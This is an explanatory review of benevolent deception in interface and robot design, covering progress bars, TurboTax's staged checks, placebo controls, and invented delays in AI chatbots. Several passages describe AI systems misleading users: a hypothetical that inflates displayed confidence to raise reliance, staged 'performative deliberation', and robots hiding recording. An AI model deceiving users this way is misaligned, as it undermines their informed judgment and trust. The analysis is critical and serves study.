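# Benevolent Deception in Human-Computer and Human-Robot Interaction Design

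## What benevolent deception means

Benevolent deception is design that causes a false belief in the person who uses it and that its defenders justify as good for that person. A clear example is the fake bus stop outside the Benrath Senior Center in Düsseldorf, which has a bench and an official-looking sign. Patients with dementia who leave the building to go home see the sign and wait, and after a while someone comes and invites them back inside. *How Should We Program Computers to Deceive?*, a Pacific Standard magazine article, counts the stop as a user interface of a sort. Most of the other examples come from software, machines in public places and robots.

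Deception here means deliberately causing a false belief through a statement, display or behaviour. This definition is fairly standard. Chadwick and Stanyer (2021) reviewed thirty years of research across the social sciences and found that most accounts require intent, and that the literature also considers whether the recipient ends up with a false belief or understanding.

Intent is hard to attribute when the deceiver is a machine. In *Robot Betrayal*, an article on the ethics of robotic deception, Danaher notes that a robot may mislead people about whether it has intentions at all. He expects that the purpose of the deception will often come from the people who designed or manufactured the robot, though he allows that a sophisticated enough robot might develop deceptive goals of its own. For a progress bar, it is enough to say that someone on a product team decided what the user should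 believe.

A deceptive message can also be true. Danaher starts from an account by Alistair Isaac and Will Bridewell, in which every conversation has standing norms, usually of truth-telling, and a speaker deceives by breaking them to serve an ulterior motive. One of their examples is paltering, which means distracting someone with an irrelevant truth. By contrast, if a friend asks what you thought of her poem and you say "you must have put a lot of work into it," you are being evasive, but Isaac and Bridewell consider this within the ordinary standards of conversation. Danaher finds the account incomplete because it covers only speech, and a robot can also mislead by how it looks and moves.

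Simplification is different from deception, although writers on the subject often treat the two as the same. Pacific Standard calls the computer desktop, with its folders and trashcan, perhaps the most familiar deception. VICE's *If My Smartphone Was Really That Smart It Would Lie To Me* suggests that even the command line, where a user types instructions instead of dragging icons, is arguably deceptive, since it also hides what the machine is doing. This definition seems too broad to be useful, because it would make the bonnet of a car a deception. Nobody who drags a file into a folder thinks the folder is a physical object, and the user is right to expect that the file will still be there tomorrow. A user's mental model is her picture of how the system works and what it is doing, and a good metaphor gives her a model that is crude but accurate where she needs it.

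A metaphor can still become deceptive. VICE's list of lies includes the puff of smoke in which a deleted file disappears. A user who sees it may conclude that the data no longer exists, but on many systems deletion at first only frees the space for reuse. Whether this is deception depends on whether anyone intended her to draw that conclusion.

Deception is intentional, so a road left off a map by mistake is an error rather than a deception, even if it misleads drivers. Designers can, however, deceive users about errors. The engineers of early electronic telephone exchanges let misrouted calls go through, and callers blamed their own dialling.

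### Adar, Tan and Teevan's paper

Adar, Tan and Teevan (2013), in *Benevolent Deception in Human Computer Interaction*, made these designs a distinct topic in human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computers and how to design for them. Eytan Adar is a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, and Desney Tan and Jaime Teevan were at Microsoft Research. They criticized the field for concentrating on eradicating malicious deception and ignoring cases where deception does some good.

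VICE reports that Adar thought he had coined the phrase "benevolent deception," but Pacific Standard traces it to medicine, where doctors have long argued over whether to leave out details of a grim diagnosis. The connection to medicine matters because patients have far less knowledge and power than their doctors, and software users are in a similar position with the people who make the software.

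The paper opposes the principle that "good design is honest", one of ten that the German industrial designer Dieter Rams laid down in the 1970s. Rams explained the principle more narrowly than the slogan suggests, writing that a good product "does not attempt to manipulate the consumer with promises that cannot be kept". The Düsseldorf bus stop breaks even this rule, since it promises a bus that never comes. A machine that understates a patient's effort so that she will try harder arguably follows it, since it promises her nothing.

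Adar and colleagues counter Rams with a line from a 2004 paper by Gilbert Cockton: "Traditional disciplines have delivered truth. The goal of HCI is to deliver value." This argument is weaker than it sounds, because truth is often the value that people want from a display. For example, a reassuring but wrong time estimate doesn't help someone decide whether to wait for a download or go to lunch.

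To analyse cases, they borrow the model of means, motive and opportunity from criminology. Detectives ask whether a suspect had a way to commit the crime, a reason to commit it and a chance to do so, and designers can ask the same about a deception. At the Düsseldorf bus stop, the motive is to keep patients from wandering into the city and setting off a police search, and the means are a bench and a sign. The opportunity presumably arises because the patients still recognise a bus stop and trust an official sign, but do not remember that no bus came last time. The deception therefore relies on the same impairment that makes these patients easy to wrong. The model applies equally well to deception by a con artist and by a nurse, which it distinguishes only by motive.

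The paper's examples, as Pacific Standard describes them, range from malevolent to benevolent. Malevolent deceptions benefit a system's owner at the user's expense, such as an advertisement that tricks people into clicking on it when they are trying to close it. Designs that cover up a system failure, which the article calls relatively benign, fall in between, as do designs that get users to behave in ways that help the system perform. Benevolent deceptions are meant for the user's own good, such as signs that overstate the wait in a theme-park queue and machines that give impatient people a sense of control.

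Speech recognition is an example of deception that improves performance. Some recognition software works better with a person's normal speech than with the halting, robotic delivery many people adopt when talking to a machine. Designers therefore make the software sound more human than strict honesty would allow. The user relaxes and speaks normally, so the software makes fewer mistakes. If she also comes to believe that something in the machine understands her, that false belief helps the product work.

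Adar wanted designers to think deliberately about choices they were already making. He told Pacific Standard that it was not clear they had "a good grasp" of how to decide between transparency and deception. He suggested to VICE that they consider who chose the goal. He found it ethically questionable for a company to decide what kind of person its user ought to be and mislead her accordingly, but thought it "probably more ethically okay" for an interface to deceive her towards a goal she had chosen herself. He also saw a difficulty with this, since a person who has asked to be deceived knows that it is happening. According to VICE, he still held that honesty and transparency are generally the best option.

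### "As well as the developer"

The paper's abstract defines benevolent deception as "deception aimed at benefitting the user as well as the developer". Readers can easily miss that this definition includes the developer's benefit. In *Computationally Mediated Pro-Social Deception*, Van Kleek, Murray-Rust and colleagues (2016) likewise describe the paper as a record of designs that manipulate users' mental models to benefit both designers and users.

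Under this definition, a deception can be benevolent even if the developer profits from it. It would be hard to write a workable definition that excluded such cases, because companies nearly always gain from the commercial interfaces they make. When TurboTax, an American tax program, shows a customer staged checks of her return, the same animation may reassure her and keep her business. But the definition also makes it easy to mistake one benefit for the other. A company can usually measure its own gain, in sales or fewer complaints, but it has less reason to measure the user's gain and may simply assume it. Evidence that a deceptive design "works" is therefore of little use unless it shows who benefits. The same screen could be benevolent deception in one company's product and a dark pattern (a design that steers or misleads users against their own interests) in another's.

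"Aimed at" is also a loose phrase, because it describes an intention that the design may not achieve. Someone who defends a deception as benevolent makes a claim about the user's welfare that may be wrong.

Van Kleek and colleagues describe white lies as socially acceptable lies that do the hearer little or no harm. This is a lower standard than benevolent deception, which must benefit the hearer. Castelfranchi predicted that computers would deceive people on purpose, sometimes for good reasons, and gives the example of an information system that misinforms an unauthorised user to protect confidential data. Even if the reason is good, this deception is not benevolent in the sense used here, because it protects someone other than the person deceived.

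### Two ways of sorting deceptive robots

Robotics has a stricter notion, based only on benefit to the person deceived. *A Taxonomy of Robot Deception and its Benefits in HRI* (Shim and Arkin, 2013) classifies robot deception by target, beneficiary and method. The target is either a human or something else, such as an animal or another robot. The beneficiary is either the deceiver (self-oriented deception) or the one deceived (other-oriented deception). The method is either physical, using the robot's body, or behavioural, using its actions. With two options for each, the taxonomy has eight types.

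A soft robot from Harvard that changes colour to match its surroundings is an example of physical, self-oriented deception of humans. When a therapy robot shows a patient less force than she has exerted, the deception is behavioural and other-oriented, as it is for most of the robots defended as benevolent. The scheme depends on identifying the beneficiary correctly, which can be difficult. Shim and Arkin class a robot sheepdog's deception as other-oriented, which makes the sheep the beneficiaries, yet they say its purpose is to control the flock.

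Shim and Arkin (2016) use the term other-oriented deception for robot deception that benefits people, and they too take motive, method and opportunity from criminology. They turn the model into something closer to a program. The robot's software first has to determine whether there is any reason to deceive in the situation. It then needs a set of misleading alternatives to the true action, and a way to choose among them at the right moment. Shim and Arkin derive these alternatives from an older distinction between hiding the truth and showing something false. For example, if the true action is to hold up three fingers, the robot can hide the number by keeping its hand down or show a false one by holding up two.

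Danaher sorts deceptions by what the false belief is about. In external state deception, a robot misleads someone about the world outside itself. For example, a voice assistant might forecast sunshine when its data indicate rain. In superficial state deception, the robot feigns a state or capacity that it lacks. The usual example is a companion robot that cries or expresses concern for its owner but feels nothing. In hidden state deception, the robot conceals a state or capacity that it has. Danaher gives the example of a social robot that turns its eyes away from a user while a hidden camera keeps recording her.

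Scholars disagree about whether feigned emotion belongs on this list. The sociologist Sherry Turkle, whom Danaher quotes, holds that "simulated feeling is never feeling, simulated love is never love", and that such displays trick people into seeing a mutual relationship where there is none. Luisa Damiano and Paul Dumouchel reply that a crying robot triggers an immediate emotional reaction that does not depend on any belief about what goes on inside the machine. If they are right, the reaction involves no false belief and so, by the definition above, no deception. Danaher's view is closer to theirs than to Turkle's, and he objects most strongly to hidden states, which he treats as a kind of betrayal. The disagreement is at least partly empirical, since researchers could ask the owners of such robots what they believe. An engineer and a patient with dementia might well give different answers.

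The two schemes classify different aspects of a deception, and describing a single case can require both. The therapy robot's display is other-oriented in Shim and Arkin's scheme. It is external in Danaher's because the force a patient exerts is a fact about her, not the robot.

### Confidence and calibration

Some systems also display a number about themselves. A program that reads an X-ray or forecasts the weather may attach to its answer a confidence, the probability it gives that the answer is correct. Calibration is the match between such probabilities and what happens. Suppose that a weather service predicts rain on ten different days, each time with 70% confidence. If it rains on seven of them, the forecasts match the outcomes. Five wet days would suggest that the service was overconfident, and nine that it was underconfident. Put generally, for every probability *p*, of the answers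 given with confidence *p*, a share *p* should be right:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

A fair test takes far more than ten forecasts. Even if the service were perfectly calibrated and the days were independent, exactly seven of the ten days would be wet only about 27% of the time. A service can also be calibrated without being well informed. In a town where it rains on seven days in ten, a service that forecasts rain with 70% confidence every day is calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

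The distinction between deception and error also applies to these numbers. Suppose a system shows 90% confidence in answers that are right 70% of the time. If its builders never checked, the system is badly calibrated, which is an error. If they know that 70% is the best estimate and have it show 90% anyway, they are misreporting its confidence, which is deception. Lowering a raw output of 90% to 70% because similar past answers were right 70% of the time is neither, since the adjusted figure is the best estimate.

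A designer might misreport a program's confidence for the user's own good. Suppose a person gets six decisions in ten right on her own, and a program that advises her gets seven in ten right and displays 70% confidence. If she follows it on half of her decisions, without being able to tell when its advice is better than her own judgment, she can expect to get 6.5 in ten right. If a display of 90% led her to follow it every time, she could expect seven. The false figure would help her by increasing her reliance, meaning how far she follows the advice. But she would also underestimate how often the program fails, and might follow it on a decision where a 30% chance of error should have stopped her.

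The figures are invented, but the example has the same structure as the Düsseldorf bus stop. In both, someone deliberately causes a false belief for the benefit of the person who holds it. The documented cases can help settle whether the conditions that would excuse a dummy button or a care robot's white lie would also permit an AI system to display a level of confidence it does not have so that people make better decisions.

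## Progress bars and invented waits

Designers can mislead people about software waits in several ways. They can alter the speed of a progress bar while the program is working, show a bar that isn't connected to any work, or add a wait the program doesn't need. The last two often go together, because designers need something on the screen to explain an invented wait.

The false beliefs also differ, because a bar that moves at a misleading speed affects what people believe about time, whereas an invented wait affects what they believe about effort or thoroughness. Misjudging a short wait by half a second rarely matters, but wrongly believing that a program has double-checked a tax return could matter a great deal, because the person who signs the return may not check it herself.

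### Bars that speed up

A progress bar is usually supposed to be linear, so it is half full when the program has done half the work. Many bars stall and jump anyway, because disk and network speeds vary and programs are bad at predicting them. *Rethinking the Progress Bar* (Harrison, Amento and colleagues, 2007) tested which kinds of movement make a wait feel shorter.

They wrote nine functions that turn the share of the work done, *x*, into the share of the bar filled, *f(x)*. One was linear. The others paused early or late, moved in waves, slowed down or sped up. The gentler of the two accelerating functions, called Power, was

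$$f(x) = \left(x + 0.3(1 - x)\right)^2$$

When half of the work is done, *x* is 0.5. The expression in brackets is then 0.5 + 0.15 = 0.65, and squaring it gives a bar that is about 42% full. The steeper function, Fast Power, replaces 0.3 with 0.5 and the square with an eighth power. At the same point it gives 0.75 to the eighth power, so the bar is only about 10% full. When nine-tenths of the work is done, the bar is about 66% full, so the last third fills during the last tenth of the work.

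Twenty-two people from two computer research laboratories watched pairs of progress bars, one after the other, and said which felt faster or that the two felt the same. Every bar took 5.5 seconds. More people found each of the two accelerating bars faster than the linear bar than found it slower, by a margin of 13 people for Fast Power and seven for Power. The bars that moved in waves or paused near the end felt slowest. Harrison and colleagues connect this with memory research suggesting that people judge an experience mostly by its most intense moment and its end.

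These answers show which bars felt faster but not by how much. In *Faster progress bars*, Harrison, Yeo and Hudson (2010) measured the size of such an effect, this time by changing how the bar looked. Some of their bars pulsed between light and dark blue, and others had pale moving ripples. In a first round of comparisons, 20 volunteers watched pairs of five-second bars. Many felt that a bar was faster when its pulses sped up than when they slowed down. Bars also felt faster when the ripples moved left, against the direction of filling, especially if the ripples slowed down towards the end.

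The researchers then compared this rippled bar with a plain one, adjusting the duration until the two felt equally long. According to *Studies breakdown and topic preparation* (2018), notes by students planning a replication, 16 people took part in this last experiment. Gizmodo's *Visual Tricks Can Make Downloads Seem Quicker* reports that a rippled bar that ran for 5.61 seconds felt as long as a plain bar that ran for 5 seconds, and one that ran for 16.75 seconds felt like 15. In both cases the wait felt between 10% and 11% shorter than it was.

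The ripples are about as harmless as a deception can be. The bar still fills in step with the work, so it shows progress accurately, and the user can check a clock if the time matters to her. The ripples may not deceive her at all, since she may never form a belief about how many seconds have passed. On their laboratory's page, Harrison and colleagues go further and argue that subjective time is the most important kind. That seems true for someone with nothing to do but watch the bar, but actual time seems to matter more to someone with a train to catch.

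An accelerating bar is harder to defend, because it misstates how much work remains. Suppose an installation takes ten minutes and uses Fast Power. After five minutes, the bar is 10% full. A user who assumes the bar is linear will expect to wait another 45 minutes, though only five remain. She might cancel the installation or leave the office. Harrison and colleagues tested only 5.5-second bars, which give people little time to make such a decision, and said that longer waits needed testing.

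Wang, Kang and Rau (2022), in *The Magic of Slow-to-Fast and Constant*, review experiments in which the progress bar influenced whether people gave up. Conrad and colleagues (2010) found that people were less likely to abandon a task if the early feedback showed fast progress. A meta-analysis by Villar and colleagues (2013) found that people were more patient with indicators that started fast and slowed down, and less patient with the reverse. So the bar that feels quickest in a five-second comparison may be the one that makes people quit a longer task. A designer who wants people to finish a questionnaire would then have a reason to exaggerate their early progress, which benefits the designer more clearly than the respondents.

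Wang and colleagues also cast doubt on the original finding. They asked 20 students to compare a five-second bar of changing speed with a constant-speed bar, whose length the researchers adjusted after each answer. After 40 comparisons, they estimated that the constant bar had to run for 5.67 seconds to feel as long as a bar that slowed down. For a bar that sped up, the estimate was 5.10 seconds, which was not statistically distinguishable from 5. The formulas for these two bars appear to be swapped in the paper's table, but the discussion of their final speeds fits their names. If the formulas were swapped, the accelerating bar was 25% full halfway through, which puts it between Power and Fast Power, and a gentler curve does not explain the difference in results.

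Both experiments suggest avoiding a bar that slows near the end, but on Wang and colleagues' evidence an honest linear bar works as well as an accelerating one. To make a bar accelerate honestly, Harrison and colleagues suggest that an installer do its slow or unreliable steps first, such as fetching updates from a remote server, so that progress really does speed up near the end. They advise against altering the bar for steady processes such as copying a file, where an ordinary bar is accurate. Their case for altering it is strongest when progress is hard to predict, as in defragmenting a hard drive, because the altered bar does not replace an accurate one.

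### TurboTax's staged checks

TurboTax showed its customers animated checks that were not tracking any work. In *Why Some Apps Use Fake Progress Bars* (The Atlantic, 2017), Waddell described preparing his own tax return. On a page where the program would supposedly "look over every detail", a picture of a tax form lit up line by line in yellow or green. Waddell wondered why this took so long, since he had assumed the program was checking his entries as he made them.

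He and a colleague, Andrew McGill, read the website's source code. Once the animation began, it did not appear to communicate with the company's servers. Every customer saw the same animation for the same length of time. At least one other page worked the same way, with three bars that purported to show a search for "every possible tax break".

This evidence is about the animation and doesn't show how well TurboTax checked the return. The program may have checked everything earlier, in a fraction of a second. If so, a customer who believed that it had looked for errors would be right, but she would be wrong about when it looked and how long it took. She might also believe that it had made an extra, final check, but the animation is not a good reason to think so.

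Rob Castro, a spokesperson for TurboTax's parent company, Intuit, told Waddell that completing a tax return often involves stress and anxiety. He said the company used "content, animation, movement, etc." to offset these and reassure customers that their returns were accurate and that they were getting all the money they deserved. He did not claim that the animation tracked anything.

This defence of benevolent deception is incomplete, because peace of mind about a tax return is good for a customer only if the return is correct. The animation plays the same way whether or not it is. Software can detect inconsistent figures, but it may be unable to detect that she forgot to enter a payment from a second job. Suppose that one return in twenty contains a mistake that would cost its owner $400 and that she would find by rereading it. Rereading is then worth $20 to her on average, which she loses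 if the animation persuades her to skip it. Waddell gives no figures on how many customers skip rereading, so the harm is plausible but not proven.

Intuit's interest is easier to identify. Waddell points out that customers who think TurboTax is working hard may be more willing to pay the $50 or $100 Intuit charges at the end. He adds that Intuit, which has lobbied against proposals to make American taxes much simpler, benefits if the task looks difficult. The Federal Trade Commission's later case against the company concerned its advertising of TurboTax as "free", not these animations.

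Waddell collected several other invented waits. A loan-approval app delayed its decisions so that customers would not find them suspicious, and a site that recommended phone plans slowed down to convince people that their results were personal. Facebook did something similar on its safety page. The progress bar on a Verizon page was only a timer, so even if real work was going on, the bar could not show whether it had stopped.

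Adar had added a similar delay to a game nearly two decades before Waddell interviewed him. Two players negotiated a price on separate mobile devices, and the software encrypted their bids, sent them wirelessly and compared them almost instantly. The speed confused players, whose reaction Adar recalled as "Wow, was that it?" His team added an animation that filled the screen with asterisks. The players seemed more delighted and perhaps more confident, but the team never formally tested this.

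Adar's game is the best case for an invented wait. The players wrongly assumed that a secure comparison must take time. The delay did not correct this assumption, but it led them to conclude, correctly, that the software had handled their bids carefully. However, the same asterisks would have reassured them just as well if the software had not encrypted anything.

### The labor illusion

In *The Labor Illusion*, Buell and Norton (2011) tested whether people value a service more when they see it apparently working. They built imitation travel and dating websites, which let them control how long a search took and what it returned. In the travel experiments, some participants saw only a progress bar while they waited. Others also saw a changing list of the sites the service was supposedly searching and the fares it was finding. Buell and Norton call this display "operational transparency", although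 there was no real search to see.

In the first experiment, 266 people searched for the same trip. Some got their results at once, and the rest waited between 10 and 60 seconds. Everyone saw the same flights and prices. They then answered four questions about the service, including its quality and what they would pay for it, and Buell and Norton averaged the answers into a score out of seven. The average score was 5.36 for people who watched the list and 4.96 for people who waited with only the bar. With both displays, scores generally fell as the wait grew.

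The second experiment set a slow site against an instant one. Each of 118 people used both, got the same flights from each and chose the one they preferred. The percentages are those who chose the slow site:

| What the slow site displayed | 30-second wait | 60-second wait |
|---|---|---|
| Progress bar and list of sites searched | 62% | 63% |
| Progress bar only | 42% | 23% |

Most people therefore preferred to wait a minute for results they could have had immediately, as long as they saw the list. This preference is poor evidence that the illusion was good for them, because they did not know the list was staged and might have chosen differently if they had known.

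Buell and Norton next tested whether the effect arose simply because people learned from the list how many sites the service covered. In a third experiment, with 143 people, some saw a message before the search that named the 100 sites the service was about to search, then waited 30 seconds with only the progress bar. On average, they estimated that it had searched 53 sites, compared with 28 for people who had watched the list change, but they gave the service a lower score, 4.49 compared with 5.13. People who waited without either kind of list gave it an average of 3.82.

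People's scores followed how much effort they thought the service had made for them, and how grateful and positive they felt towards the company. The number of sites they thought it had searched did not explain the scores. Buell and Norton's explanation is that people feel they should return the favour when someone works hard for them. If so, the staged list makes people feel indebted for work that no one did. One of the three questions used to measure effort was about how thorough the search had been. Someone who thinks a site has searched thoroughly has less reason to look for a cheaper fare elsewhere, though Buell and Norton did not measure whether anyone stopped looking.

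A fourth experiment, with 116 people, varied the amount of work the service appeared to do. Half used a service that listed 3 sites and half used one that listed 36. Everyone waited 30 seconds and got the same best flight. People noticed the difference in the number of sites, but the amount of work had no significant effect on the scores overall. Watching the search raised the average score from 4.46 to 4.89, along with satisfaction and people's stated intention to use the service again. When Buell and Norton analyzed the two halves separately, the benefit of the display was clear for 36 sites but not for 3. Even so, people seem to have responded more to the appearance of effort than to its amount. This weakens the defense that a staged display shows customers how thorough a service really is.

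In the fifth experiment, showing effort backfired in one case. Buell and Norton asked 280 people to enter their preferences on a dating site called "Perfect Match", which gave them a match either at once or after 15 or 30 seconds. In the version that showed effort, a counter ticked through 127 candidates while the site displayed the traits the user had asked for. Everyone received the same profile, with a compatibility score of 96.4%, but the photograph was attractive, average or unattractive, as rated by an earlier group.

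When the match had an attractive photograph, people who watched the search for 15 seconds scored the service 4.06, against 3.34 for an instant result, a difference just short of statistical significance. When the photograph was unattractive, they scored it 2.47, clearly below the 3.24 for an instant result. After 30 seconds of visible searching, the score for an unattractive match fell to 2.10, and the advantage for an attractive match disappeared. For average matches, no individual comparison with instant service was significant. Visible effort seems to make people blame a service more when the best match it finds is poor, and it cannot make up for a longer wait than they expect.

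These experiments show what a company could gain from a staged search, but much less about what its users gain, because no one got a cheaper flight or a better match. If an airline search takes 15 seconds and the site shows which airlines it is searching during that time, the display is honest. Buell and Norton write that inventing the labour "moves closer to an ethical boundary", and they warn that a company may lose the benefit if customers suspect manipulation.

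### Delays in AI chat systems

The practice has returned with chatbots, which can often answer faster than people expect from a thoughtful reply. *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025) summarises earlier experiments in which users of text chatbots preferred a short delay to either a long one or none, because it seemed more realistic. A typing indicator, such as moving dots, made novice users feel more strongly that someone was present. In chats between people, users preferred an indicator to a blank screen, but under time pressure they became frustrated even with one.

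Most current chatbots show some animation of this kind. ChatGPT has used a pulsing dot and Claude a pulsing star-like shape, while Gemini has combined a rotating star with a series of progress bars. When the system is preparing an answer, a pulsing dot is no more deceptive than an hourglass. The wait would be invented if the company held back an answer that was ready.

Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, held answers back in this way to see how people would interpret the delay. They built a chat page around GPT-4o, OpenAI's large language model (LLM), and set the time before the first words appeared to 2, 9 or 20 seconds. After that, the text always arrived at the same speed. They assigned each of 240 American adults, all regular users of AI assistants, one delay for the whole session. About half did creative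 tasks, such as writing a slogan, and the others did advice tasks, such as improving a reply to a friend who wanted to change careers. During the wait, participants saw only a pulsing cursor, with no label to suggest that the system was thinking.

People judged the slower answers somewhat better. On a seven-point scale, average ratings for thoughtfulness were 5.76 after 2 seconds, 6.09 after 9 and 6.11 after 20. Ratings for usefulness rose from 6.19 after 2 seconds to 6.44 after 9, but the rating after 20 seconds did not differ reliably from either. The differences were small, and all the ratings were high. Participants wrote their own prompts, so they did not all read the same answers, but the same model wrote every answer and the researchers assigned the delays at random.

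The delay seems to have improved people's opinion of the answers, but there was no sign that they relied on them more. The delay did not make people say that they trusted the answers more, and it did not change how many prompts they wrote or how often they copied and pasted text. These counts are only indirect evidence about reliance, since a person may copy an answer in order to rewrite it. The tasks also had no right answers, so the experiment could not show whether people followed bad advice more readily when it came slowly.

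Of the 140 participants who noticed a delay, 43 said they took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing. Only five described using the time themselves, for example to plan the next question or reread the instructions. Tan and colleagues cite research in which well-presented delays helped people distinguish correct from incorrect advice and made them less likely to rely too much on AI. They also cite evidence that people judge slower algorithmic advice to be more accurate. A pause can therefore make users more careful or more credulous, presumably depending on whether they spend it thinking about the problem or about how hard the machine is working.

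Tan and colleagues report that in an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, showing a message such as "Analyzing your request..." during a pause increased trust and made the system seem more transparent. Tan and colleagues also discuss a classification by Shi, who uses the term "performative deliberation" for hesitation or slow, staged output that imitates mental effort and leads users to think a system has done more reasoning than it has.

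However, it can be reasonable for users to treat slowness as a sign of care. Many AI systems now offer a slower mode that works through a problem at length before answering, and the extra time often improves accuracy. Invented delays exploit this association. If chatbots paused for effect on easy questions, users would find it harder to tell when a system had done more work and its answer deserved more confidence.

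Tan and colleagues suggest that developers might deliberately pace their systems' answers even when a model could reply sooner, though they also want users to have an explanation of the pacing or control over it. Their participants wrote between five and six prompts each on average, so raising the delay from 2 seconds to 9 made each person wait roughly 40 seconds longer, in return for a slightly better impression of answers from the same model. A developer who wants to give people time to think can do so without deception, by telling them that the answer is ready and inviting them to write down their own first.

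## Buttons that do nothing and failures kept hidden

A staged search misleads people about how much work a program has done. Designers can also mislead people about how much control they have, or hide failures from them. Either way, the user keeps believing that the system works and does what she tells it to do.

### Crossings, lifts and office thermostats

A placebo control is a button or setting that does not do what it appears to do. The usual examples are pedestrian crossing buttons and the buttons that close lift doors. Pacific Standard states that many of these do not work and exist only to give impatient people a false sense of agency, and VICE calls the lift button a lie. Neither article cites an engineer, a manufacturer or a city as evidence, and the claim is only partly right.

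Traffic lights can give pedestrians a turn only when someone presses the button, or in every cycle regardless. Some junctions switch between these methods during the day, so the same button may do nothing at rush hour and work at midnight. New York City has the best-known examples of buttons that stopped working altogether. Most of them stopped when computers took over the timing of the lights, and the city left many in place. These buttons once worked, so nobody installed them to calm people down.

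A door-close button can also seem to do nothing because American accessibility rules require lift doors to stay open long enough for people who move slowly, and the button cannot shorten this time. A passenger who presses it right away sees no result, though it may work a few seconds later.

Office thermostats best fit the popular story of deliberately fake controls, because some heating engineers admit to installing dummies to stop staff from complaining. The evidence is mostly anecdotes and informal trade surveys, so it is unclear how common this is. These engineers intend to mislead people, unlike a city that leaves disconnected crosswalk buttons in place and lets people believe they work.

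A pedestrian who knew a button was dead would save herself a press, but she would still have to wait for the light. The popular story may do her more harm than the button, because if she concludes that all crossing buttons are fake, she may not press a working one and miss her turn. The office worker has more to lose from not knowing. If she knew the thermostat was a dummy, she could bring a jumper or ask the building manager for more heat instead of turning the dial and waiting.

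Defenders of placebo controls say that people benefit from feeling in control. Some support for this came from research suggesting that people feel more likely to win a lottery if they choose their own ticket, even though every ticket has the same chance. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, a *Psychological Science* paper, tested the idea in 17 experiments with 10,825 people and found that choice rarely had this effect. Because the experiments were about choosing between options, pressing a dead button might still soothe someone who does not expect a better outcome from it, but a designer who claims that benefit would need to measure it.

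### Placebo settings in social media feeds

Social media settings are easier to fake than thermostats because users can rarely check whether they work. Someone who asks to see fewer posts of a certain kind does not know what she would have seen otherwise.

In *The illusion of control*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2018) tested whether a setting that didn't work could still please people. They gave Twitter users a feed with a slider that supposedly adjusted how popular the posts were. In the placebo version, the slider put posts in random order. Compared with having no setting, the placebo raised satisfaction with the feed by about one point on a seven-point scale. When posts did not match the setting, participants easily found reasons to think they did.

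Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, including Vaccaro, tested the effect again in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (2025) and found it was much smaller. They analysed results from 762 American adults who each browsed a Twitter feed for 60 seconds. Some had a working slider, which sorted conversations into seven levels by number of likes. Others had a placebo slider, which shuffled the conversations and split them into seven arbitrary groups. The rest had either no setting or a button that only swapped the first two conversations.

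The largest difference in satisfaction between any two groups was about 0.13 points, after conversion to a seven-point scale. That difference was between the working slider and a randomly ordered feed with no setting, so the placebo slider had a smaller effect. One reason is that only 64 of the 226 people who had the placebo slider used it. Hsu and colleagues estimated that using it raised the chance that a person reported feeling in control from 8% to 12%, and had a similarly small effect on satisfaction. In follow-up experiments, they analysed 123 people who browsed their own Twitter feeds. More of these people used the sliders, but average satisfaction was about the same with the working slider as with no setting.

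The design also let Hsu and colleagues compare explanations for the effect. Only people who used a slider seemed slightly more satisfied, which fits the idea that they expected a better feed and then felt they had got one. If people simply enjoyed clicking, the swap button should have pleased them too. If they liked having an option, those who ignored the slider should have been more satisfied than people without one. People who saw a random feed without a slider were no happier, so the surprise of a random feed probably does not explain the effect either. However, people chose for themselves whether to use the slider, so those who did may have differed from the others in ways the analysis missed.

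Hsu and colleagues suggest that the effect was larger in 2018 because the slider had a real use. In that experiment, people saw ten posts at a time, and moving the slider brought them new ones, which is useful even if the slider ignores popularity. Some of the satisfaction may therefore have come from this benefit rather than from a placebo effect.

How much harm a fake setting does depends on what people use it for. A popularity slider that shuffles posts at random does little harm to someone passing the time, but it misleads someone who uses it to find out which opinions are popular, and many people get their news from social media. Hsu and colleagues conclude that placebo settings for feeds are rarely ethical, but allow exceptions. For example, a site might ignore requests for more dieting videos from a user with an eating disorder, on the argument that she would endorse this to protect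 her health.

A privacy setting that gives a false sense of control can have serious consequences. Hsu and colleagues describe a Facebook setting that appeared to restrict a person's data to friends, although the company still shared the data with outside apps that those friends used. A lawsuit and a $5 billion settlement followed. Users who had known this could have posted less or removed earlier posts. Fake settings may also damage trust in real ones. Some people already expect to keep seeing personalised advertisements after they opt out, and Hsu and colleagues suggest that such distrust can make even a working setting less satisfying.

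### Help from an AI that isn't there

A medical placebo is a treatment with no active ingredient, such as a sugar pill, that can make patients feel better because they expect it to. Researchers have tested whether imaginary help from AI works the same way. They mostly wanted to know whether high expectations distort tests of new technology, but their results also bear on whether a false belief about a machine can improve what people do.

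In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) gave people scrambled words to solve. They told some participants that an AI would watch them through a webcam, work out how stressed they were and choose puzzles to suit. No AI was involved, and the puzzles did not adapt.

In the main comparison, 75 people attempted 40 puzzles with the supposed AI and 40 without it. They expected to solve 24.4 with its help and 21.1 on their own, but they solved about 24 each time (61.2% and 60.8%). The false belief happened to make their forecasts more accurate, because they had underestimated what they could do alone. But it also led them to credit a machine with their own work, as they still rated their performance with the AI more highly afterwards.

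People whose expectations rose most with the AI also tended to improve most with it. Kosch and colleagues treat this as partial support for an effect on performance, but practice could explain it. Someone who did the AI round second might expect more and solve more because she had already done 40 puzzles.

Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance*, did find a small improvement. They flashed a letter on a screen for a twentieth of a second and asked people which of two letters it was. Participants wore electrodes and believed, to varying degrees, that an AI was using their stress levels to adjust the pace. When the display showed that the AI was active, they answered in 604 milliseconds on average and were right 90.1% of the time, compared with 611 milliseconds and 89.4% when it showed that the AI was off. They sped up more between the first and second halves of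 the experiment, by 23 milliseconds, presumably through practice.

It is also unclear whether belief caused the improvement. When the researchers revealed the trick, 10 of the 64 participants said they had not believed in the AI, and another 27 said they had been partly suspicious. The effect on speed did not depend on these answers, although people may not accurately remember what they believed before they learned the truth.

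Kloft and colleagues told about half of the participants that the AI made users perform worse and feel more stressed, but these people still expected to do better with it. In an online follow-up with 90 people, everyone read the negative description, and some had to answer questions correctly to show they had understood it. Those who had to answer questions expected less from the AI than the others did, but still thought it would make them faster and improve their overall performance. Telling people that a system is poor may therefore not be enough to correct their expectations.

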